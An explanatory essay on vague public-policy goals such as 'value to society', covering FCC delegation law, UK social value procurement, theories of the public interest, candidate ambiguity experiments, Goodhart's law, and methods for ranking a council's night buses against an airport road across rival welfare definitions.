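Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, called the law "little more than a blank check". The law tells the FCC to "consider" how essential and how widely used a service is, and for decades the FCC had taken this to mean that a service need not pass every test. The justices also disagreed about how much the programme had grown. Gorsuch compared 2024 with 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled after inflation. Kagan started from 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found that it had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4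 billion.

Kagan answered Gorsuch that a service must pass every test, whatever the FCC used to think. The Supreme Court therefore settled part of the meaning itself, which it had been much less willing to do in 1943. The legal blog Notice & Comment suggests that the Court now tolerates vague instructions from Congress because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. In 2024, for example, it stopped deferring to their interpretations of unclear laws. Officials still make most of the decisions about what the public interest requires, but judges have more say over the limits of officials' power.

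### "Social value" in British contracts

Britain's Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 requires public bodies, mostly in England, to consider how a service they are about to buy might improve the "economic, social and environmental well-being" of their area. The Act doesn't specify how to measure these improvements or how much they should count, so a council can comply by considering them and then choosing the cheapest bid.

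Ministers and civil servants supplied the missing rules. Since January 2021, central government departments have had to give social value at least 10% of the marks when scoring bids for most large contracts. The first list of social value aims included recovery from COVID-19. The list that became compulsory in October 2025 follows the Labour government's five "missions", which include economic growth, clean energy and safer streets. Parliament did not have to redefine social value for either list.

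Bidders can count benefits that are connected to the contract but go beyond its requirements, such as apprenticeships for people working on it. A general donation to charity doesn't count. Central government assessors are supposed to judge the quality of a bidder's plan, not just how much it promises. Many local councils instead use a standard list of measures with a price for each, so a bidder can add up its promises and report a total in pounds.

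Suppose the region asks companies to bid for the night buses, with 90 marks for price and quality and 10 for social value. The first company gets 80 and 3, a total of 83. The second offers more apprenticeships, which raises its social value score, and gets 76 and 8, a total of 84. The second company wins, although its buses are worse or cost more. Neither company gets any social value marks for taking low-income residents home at 3 a.m., because that is what the contract is for.

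In the government's manual for appraising projects, however, social value includes everything that affects residents' wellbeing, so the passengers' journeys would account for most of it. Officials can use both meanings correctly. In procurement, ministers choose the aims, assessors judge the plans, and the companies decide which benefits to offer.

### Three theories of the public interest

Political theorists have tried to say what the public interest is, and they have given three main answers.

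The first is Bentham's, the sum of everyone's interests. As earlier sections showed, this favours the road if we add up unweighted pounds and the buses if we use income weights.

Brian Barry defended a second answer in *Political Argument* (1965). The public interest consists of the interests people share as members of the public, as opposed to those they have as farmers, landlords or frequent flyers. A man who drives home drunk would prefer that the police didn't test him that night, but as someone who uses the roads every day, he benefits from breath tests like everyone else. If we apply this to the two transport projects, we ignore the £450 that the road is worth to people who fly and the £200 that the buses are worth to people who work at night. The remaining benefits are mostly cleaner air and safer streets, and the buses do better on both. But a campaigner for the road could reply that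 everyone is a potential air passenger, and Barry's definition doesn't settle which roles belong to the public as a whole. Some decisions, such as which of two towns gets a hospital, may also involve few shared interests.

On the third view, the public interest is whatever results from a fair process, such as an open debate followed by a vote. The road is then in the public interest because it wins by two votes to one. An advantage of this view is that people need to agree only on the rules. But it also means nobody can say that a fair vote went against the public interest, which people on the losing side often want to say and are sometimes right about. Once the council adds the cycle lanes, the result also depends on the order of the votes.

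Two American political scientists thought it was hopeless to look for a definition of "the public interest". Frank Sorauf complained in 1957 that the term had too many meanings to be useful in analysis. Glendon Schubert reviewed the American literature for *The Public Interest* (1960) and concluded that it contained no real theory, because none of it told an official how to decide a case. Their criticism is fair when scholars use the term without choosing a meaning.

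The economist Anthony Downs replied in 1962 by looking at how people use the term "public interest". Citizens use it to judge a government by something other than their own gain. Politicians use it to ask people to accept policies that cost them money. Officials use it as a guide because their instructions never cover every case. Sorauf conceded that the term could work like a hair shirt, an uncomfortable reminder of people who have no lobby.

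Downs was right that the term has practical uses, and an exact definition might suit some of them less well. But politicians can use the vague term to win support for bad policies as easily as for good ones, much as they can use a persuasive definition.

### Do voters mind?

Downs also argued, in 1957, that parties competing for the same voters have good reason to keep their policies vague. This is hard to test with real elections because politicians tend to be vague in front of audiences that won't punish them for it. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, avoided this problem by using hypothetical candidates.

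In an August 2007 survey, 1,001 American adults said how much the government should increase or cut public services, on a seven-point scale. Each person then chose between two candidates. One took an exact position, such as a medium increase. The other typically said only whether the government should increase or decrease services, not by how much. Half the participants saw the candidates' party labels, and the other half saw the candidates identified only by letters.

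Most people chose whichever candidate was closer to their own view, and vagueness made little difference. The vague candidate won 50% of all choices, averaged across the different situations. The revealing cases are those in which a voter was equally far from the exact candidate and from the middle of the vague candidate's range:

| Equally distant candidates | Chose the vague one, no party labels | Chose the vague one, party labels |
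|---|---|---|
| Voter stood between the two | 64% | 62% |
| Exact candidate stood in the middle of the vague one's range | 32% | 50% |
| Average | 48% | 56% |

The first row matters most in practice, because swing voters often stand between the two parties. The experiment's design may partly explain the 32%. Without party labels, vagueness was the only real difference between the candidates, and participants may have taken the description as a criticism.

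Tomz and Van Houweling also replaced the vague candidate with an exact one in the middle of the same range and asked the same people to choose again. Vagueness gained the candidate a net 0.8 percentage points without party labels and 2.1 points with them. The first gain could easily be due to chance, and the second is of borderline statistical significance. Party labels seem to help the vague candidate because voters assume that a vague candidate from their own party agrees with them, but don't assume the worst about one from the other party.

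Newer studies are less consistent on whether vagueness helps candidates. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 election. It gave her little or no advantage over two rivals for the Democratic nomination. Among some participants it hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren, and it also made her less popular relative to Donald Trump. But in the laboratory elections of *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022), candidates often chose vague platforms and won notable support with them. Non-centrist voters liked these platforms more when the other candidate was a known centrist.

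The experiments suggest that vagueness usually does a candidate little harm and sometimes helps, but they don't test anything as vague as "value to society". In the 2007 experiment, voters usually knew whether the vague candidate wanted more services or fewer. They couldn't infer even that from a promise to do what is best for society.

Vagueness may win votes without being good for voters. In a theoretical model, Tolvanen (2024) finds that politicians may choose vague platforms even when voters would prefer to ban such platforms.

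### Agencies with unclear goals

After politicians win an election, government agencies have to carry out their promises. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey (2005) compared how unclear US federal agencies' goals were with how well the agencies performed. They looked at how much interpretation an agency needed to turn its mission into action, whether it could measure its results objectively, and whether it had set priorities among its goals. Agencies whose goals were less clear in these ways tended to do worse on productivity, quality of work, customer service and management.

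The performance ratings came from a survey of the agencies' own employees, who may rate their agency poorly because its goals frustrate them. Some tasks are also hard both to define and to do well. A diplomatic service will have less exact goals than an office that posts pension cheques, and clearer goals might not make diplomacy any easier.

Later work by Chan Su Jung compared individual programmes using scores from the White House budget office, and again found that unclear goals went with worse performance. These scores don't rely on employees' opinions, but they were based partly on progress towards measurable targets, so a programme without such targets could hardly score well. These studies give some reason to think that unclear goals make an agency's work harder, but they don't show that an agency would improve if Congress rewrote its mission statement.

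### In defence of vagueness

The best argument for leaving a goal vague is that it lets people act together without settling their deepest disagreements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" in 1995. Some people want to protect an endangered species because it may be useful to humans, others because they believe God made it, and others for the animals' own sake. They can all vote for the same law, which they might never pass if they had to agree on its purpose first.

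Sunstein noticed that people writing a constitution may also agree on an abstract word such as "equality" while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases. "General Welfare" is one such phrase. By agreeing on it, the drafters could finish the constitution and leave the disputes to later politicians, who could settle them one at a time. People who lose one of these disputes lose a single decision, without being told that their whole view of society is wrong.

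Boston (2013), in *The Quest for the Good Society*, likewise thinks that continuing debate about the aims of policy is inevitable and desirable. A definition fixed in 1789 would have left out the welfare of enslaved people, and few people today would want to be bound by it.

An exact goal can also lead people to game it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them as a means of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." England once required ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some ambulance services altered their figures, and Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some services' records showed a great many arrivals just before the eight-minute mark and very few just after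 it.

The same could happen with social value in contracts. If apprenticeships earn marks, a company can raise its score by calling people it would have hired anyway "apprentices", without making anyone better off.

### What vagueness costs

Goodhart's law is a better reason to use several measures, audit them and change them when people learn to cheat than to have no measure at all. The ambulance services were caught altering their records because the target was exact enough for someone to spot the suspicious pattern. If their only duty had been to respond "in the public interest", a slow service would have had no exact target to miss, and so no need to alter its records.

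Sunstein's defence works best when people already agree about the case. If all three residents want the buses, they needn't discuss why. In the example they disagree, so somebody has to choose, and a vague standard gives that person power without guidance on how to use it. Boston argues that officials can't avoid this by claiming to be neutral, since any advice on a substantive policy involves ethical judgements. Ranking the projects by unweighted pounds also involves an ethical judgement.

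Such power is more acceptable when officials have to use it openly. In 1941 the FCC published a report explaining its objections to the network contracts. Critics could attack its reasoning, and Congress could have changed the law. A vague phrase in a constitution or statute does much less harm if officials have to define it publicly before they act on it. It causes trouble when an agency takes the phrase from the statute and repeats it in a press release without anyone having defined it.

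If a goal is vague, the government can always claim to have met it. Suppose a council builds a night bus network after promising only that it will have "value to society". If the buses are full, the council can say that people needed them, and if they are empty, it can say that residents still have the security of knowing a bus will come. If the council had promised that the share of residents who feel safe walking after dark would rise by two percentage points within a year, it could have turned out to be wrong.

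## Ranking policies without an agreed definition

A council that wants to replace "value to society" with something exact may find that careful people defend several definitions. Earlier sections applied these six to the two transport projects:

| Definition | Night buses | Airport road | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of what residents would pay | £300 | £600 | Road |
| The same sum with income weights (η at 1) | £700 | £300 | Buses |
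| Majority vote | 1 vote | 2 votes | Road |
| Income of the worst-off resident, including what the project is worth | £10,200 | £10,000 | Buses |
| Sum of added life satisfaction | 0.07 | 0.08 | Road |
| Added life satisfaction with the public's weights | 4.8 | 4.3 | Buses |

Each project wins three times, but a four-to-two result would mean little because, as with a dashboard, the count depends on how we divide up the list. Adding two more income-weighted sums, with η at 1.3 and 1.5, would put the buses ahead five to three.

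### Better on every admissible definition

A more cautious method is to collect the definitions that a reasonable person could accept, call them admissible, and apply this rule:

- A policy is definitely better for society than another if it is better on every admissible definition.
- It is definitely not better if it is better on none of them.
- Otherwise the matter is unsettled.

If all six definitions are admissible, the choice between the buses and the road is unsettled. But the buses are definitely better than building nothing (leaving aside what else the money could buy). The road falls just short of being definitely better than building nothing, because the minimum rule ranks the two equally.

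The economic version of this idea comes from Sen's *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970). Sen observed that economists had assumed either that we can fully compare different people's welfare or that we can't compare it at all. Many ordinary judgements, like the earlier one about Nero and the other Romans, need something in between. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, describes Sen's method. We may not know exactly how much a gain to each person should count, but we can give a range. We then rank the options using every combination of weights within those ranges, and call one option better than another if it ranks higher every time.

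For the two projects, the result depends on how far apart the weights can be. Choosing the buses over the road gains the low-income resident £200 and costs the other two £500 between them, so the important ratio is 2.5:

- If nobody's pound can count as much as 2.5 times anyone else's, the road is definitely better.
- If the low-income resident's pound must count more than 2.5 times as much as either of the others', the buses are definitely better.
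- If it could count anywhere from one to four times as much, the matter is unsettled.

Sen's method covers the range between setting no limits on the weights, where the only definite improvements are Pareto improvements, and giving each person a single weight, where every comparison has an answer. Much later, Sen (1999) suggested comparing people's capabilities in a similar way, by relying on comparisons that different points of view agree on.

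Philosophers apply nearly the same rule to vague words and call it supervaluation. The line between bald and not bald has many acceptable positions, and each is a "sharpening" of the word. A man with no hair is bald on every sharpening, so it is true that he is bald. A man with thinning hair is bald on some sharpenings and not on others, so it is neither true nor false that he is bald. Broome points out that each of Sen's sets of weights can serve as a sharpening of "better than".

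### Are incommensurable values just vague?

Some people would say a safe journey home and a quick trip to the airport are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure both. Broome argues that incommensurability is also a kind of vagueness.

Suppose a government can preserve a rainforest or open it to business. If the economic benefits of opening it were enormous, that would be better, and if they were tiny, preserving it would be. For some range in between, neither answer seems right. Philosophers often say that within this range neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. Broome thinks this can't be correct:

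1. Suppose it is false, throughout the range, that either option is better.
2. The top of the range should be vague, because it is hard to believe that one more pound of benefit suddenly makes opening the forest better.
3. So there must be some amounts near the top for which it is false that preserving the forest is better, but neither false nor true that opening it is.
4. Opening the forest then has an advantage. If we had to give a prize to the better option, we would give it to that one without hesitating. So opening the forest is better after all.
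5. This leaves no room for the vague amounts in step 3.

Broome therefore rejects step 1. Within the range, the claim that opening the forest is better is neither true nor false, like the claim that the man with thinning hair is bald.

Step 4 is the weakest. In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who imagines preferring large countries for holidays but not caring about size otherwise. Ireland clearly isn't large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. Step 4 would imply that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome replies that Elson's preferences are contrived and that the principle may still hold in common cases. In *Incommensurability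 and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz doubts that vagueness rules out real incommensurability. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) surveys other approaches, including degrees of truth and the idea that two options can be "on a par" without being equal.

The dispute matters when a council chooses more than once. Suppose it picks the road over the buses in spring. In autumn, before work starts, the council reconsiders. The bus company now offers only a reduced network, worth 10% less to everyone who benefits, and the council picks it over the road. Each choice seems defensible alone, but residents end up with worse buses than they could have had.

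If neither option was better in either choice, it is hard to say what the council did wrong. If the comparisons were only vague, the council definitely made a mistake, though we can't say which choice was wrong. Any admissible definition that ranks the options consistently makes one of the choices wrong. If the original buses were better than the road, the spring choice was wrong. If the road was at least as good as the original buses, it was better than the reduced network, so the autumn choice was wrong. A council can pick either side of an unsettled comparison, but it shouldn't switch definitions between one decision and the next. Broome's own example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French.

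### The exponent at which the verdict changes

For income-weighted sums, we can check every exponent at once by finding the one at which the projects tie:

1. With £30,000 as the reference income, a pound counts 3^η for the low-income resident, 1 for the middle-income resident and 1 ÷ 3^η for the high-income resident. Let k stand for 3^η.
2. The buses are then worth 200k + 100, and the road is worth 150 + 450 ÷ k.
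3. Setting these equal and multiplying by k gives 200k² − 50k − 450 = 0, which simplifies to 4k² − k − 9 = 0.
4. The positive solution is k = (1 + √145) ÷ 8, or about 1.63.
5. So η = ln(1.63) ÷ ln(3), or about 0.44.

The buses rank higher whenever η is above about 0.44. If the council admits only exponents within the range of HM Treasury's evidence, 1.0 to 1.5, the buses are definitely better under income-weighted sums, and the council doesn't have to choose an exponent. But if it admits the range of 0.3 to 0.6 suggested by the experiments with American participants, the ranking is unsettled, because that range includes values on both sides of 0.44.

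### Checking every inequality-averse formula

This calculation covers only one family of formulas. There are infinitely many others, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody can check them one at a time. Economists get around this with a test called generalised Lorenz dominance. The analyst lines people up from poorest to richest, adds up their incomes from the bottom, and compares the running totals. If we treat what residents would pay for a project as extra income, the totals are:

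| | Night buses | Airport road | Buses' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest resident | £10,200 | £10,000 | £200 |
| Poorest two | £40,300 | £40,150 | £150 |
| All three | £130,300 | £130,600 | −£300 |

One distribution dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. The dominant distribution is then at least as good on every formula that adds up g(income), provided that g rises with income and never gets steeper. These formulas include the plain sum and the isoelastic function with any η. Conversely, if one distribution is at least as good on all these formulas, none of its running totals is lower. Economists usually credit the result to Anthony Shorrocks (1983) and Nanak Kakwani (1984), though Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, trace the version for populations of equal size to Tomić in 1949.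 They suggest that the test suits people who agree on the general form of the formula but not on the exact shape of g.

We can see why it works by giving an extra pound the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the poorest, middle and richest resident. For small changes, the buses' lead in the weighted total is:

(w₁ − w₂) × £200 + (w₂ − w₃) × £150 + w₃ × (−£300)

A poorer person's weight is never smaller than a richer person's, so neither bracket can be negative. If the buses were ahead on all three running totals, no such weights could put them behind, but they are behind on the last one. With weights of 3, 1 and 1/3, the buses lead by £400 + £100 − £100 = £400. With equal weights, only the last term remains and the road leads by £300. So neither project dominates the other. The same is true for life satisfaction, where the running totals are 5.05, 12.07 and 20.07 for the buses, and 5, 12.03 and 20.08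 for the road.

The name comes from the generalised Lorenz curve, which plots each running total, divided by the size of the population, against the share of people it covers. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training manual for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, point out that the curve ends at average income, so a distribution with a lower average can never dominate. The buses therefore can't dominate, and neither can the road, because it leaves the poorest resident with less. The manual also shows why economists don't use shares of income alone. If five people have incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and the richest loses 2, the shares become more equal although nobody gains. On the generalised curve, this correctly appears as a loss.

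A second manual by Bellù and Liberati recommends accepting fewer formulas when two curves cross, as they do here. The council could do this by accepting only isoelastic functions with η above 0.44, but it would have to defend that limit.

The council could also look for a better project. Suppose the night buses could also run to the airport for the same total cost, and this network would be worth £150, £160 and £310 to the three residents. The running totals would be £10,150, £40,310 and £130,620, all higher than with the road. The high-income resident would still prefer the road, so switching to the network isn't a Pareto improvement. But the network scores higher than the road on every formula of this kind, and it wins the vote by two to one.

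### Choosing the smallest regret

If there is no such project, the council could use minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for decisions under uncertainty about the facts. When the rule is applied to definitions instead, a project's regret under each definition is how far it falls short of the best project under that definition. The council would choose the project whose largest regret across the definitions is smallest.

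To compare regrets we need a common unit. One possibility is the income that would be exactly as good, if everyone had it, as the actual unequal distribution:

| Formula | Night buses | Airport road | Regret with buses | Regret with road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | £43,433 | £43,533 | £100 | £0 |
| η at 1 | £30,232 | £30,100 | £0 | £132 |
| Minimum | £10,200 | £10,000 | £0 | £200 |
| Largest regret | | | £100 | £200 |

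The council would choose the buses, since they are never more than £100 per person short of the best option.

The outcome of this compromise depends on the unit used to measure regret. Suppose the council considers only the plain sum and the income-weighted sum with η at 1, and measures regret by the difference between the totals. The regret with the buses is £300. The regret with the road is £400 if the reference income is £30,000, but only £133 if it is £10,000, so the council would choose the buses in the first case and the road in the second. The reference income changes the choice here even though it can't change which project wins under any single formula.

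An option that the council doesn't build can also affect the result. If the council considered a runway worth £1,250 to the high-income resident and costing the low-income resident £50 in noise, the largest regrets, in the table's unit, would become £300 for the buses, £200 for the road and £250 for the runway. The council would then switch from the buses to the road. Minimax regret is therefore better as a tie-breaker than as a definition of value to society.

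### Who decides what is admissible?

People most often complain that requiring definitions to agree leaves too many comparisons open, but this often accurately reflects what people know and agree on. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises policy analysts for "incredible certitude", which includes making contradictory predictions from different assumptions without expressing doubt about any of them. Manski is writing about facts, but the rival campaigners for the buses and the road did much the same with values. Manski also argues that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement. Similarly, a ranking that holds under many definitions should persuade more people than one that depends on a particular exponent.

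A harder objection to answer is that someone has to draw up the list. If the council admits only definitions that strongly favour poor people, it can call the buses "definitely better", but that result simply follows from its choice of list. Some limits are easy to defend. Broome imagines a piece of good luck that could go to a person who already has plenty and would hardly benefit, or lift someone else out of severe poverty. Anyone who thinks outcomes can be better or worse at all should agree that it would be better if the poor person got it. This rules out the view that we can never weigh one person's gain against another's, but it doesn't determine whether an exponent of 0.4 is admissible, and "admissible" is itself vague.

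A result can also hold under every definition because the inputs favour one side. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, reports a simulation in which a central planner beat two kinds of market under every set of welfare weights sampled. But sampling more weights could not have corrected two problems with the simulation. The simulation fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero, and in a representative run it assigned no firms to 40.7% of the industries in the market.

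The council still has to choose, even when the comparison is unsettled. It could hold a vote, and a councillor who thinks the buses are better could accept defeat without changing that opinion, because a view about which project is better is different from a view about how to settle disagreements. For this reason, some people would remove majority voting from the table of definitions. Whatever the council decides, it should admit that the admissible definitions did not determine its choice.

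### What to publish

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has proposed three steps for researchers whose measures depend on value judgements.

1. **State the value judgement.** Sometimes this takes one sentence, such as "we assume that well-being is a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions". Readers need it because the measure limits what researchers can find. A researcher who measures only feelings can't discover a tormented artist whose life is going well.
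2. **Check whether the result depends on a disputed judgement.** Vaccination and schooling help children on most theories of well-being, so researchers may not need to choose between theories. In other cases they do. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans with higher incomes were more satisfied with their lives, but that above about $75,000 a year their day-to-day feelings were no better. (Kahneman and two colleagues revised this in 2023, when they found that feelings keep improving with income for most people.)
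3. **If it does, consult the people affected.** Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's statistics office asked the public what its measures of national well-being should include. Alexandrova suggests going further, with moderated discussions between experts on well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a representative sample of the people it will affect.

Alexandrova accepts that such discussions are expensive and may not work. They make more sense for a national measure of well-being than for one bus network, which fits the UK government's general advice that the effort put into a proposal should match its scale, cost, complexity and risk. Any council can afford the first two steps. The second is also a practical way to apply the test of every admissible definition. If a result doesn't depend on the disputed judgement, there is no need to argue about that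 judgement any further.

Whatever it decides, the council should publish the unweighted gains to each group so that readers can apply their own weights. It should also publish the switching value, which is the value of an assumption at which the decision would change. Few residents will know what an exponent of 0.44 means, but the council can explain that the buses win under this formula if an extra pound matters more than about 2.7 times as much to someone on £10,000 as to someone on £90,000.

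Forecasts have switching values too. With η at 1, the buses rank higher as long as they are worth more than £67 to each low-income resident, far below the forecast of £200. With unweighted pounds, they would have to be worth more than £500. A resident who doubts the forecast can see how wrong it would have to be for the other project to have been the better choice.
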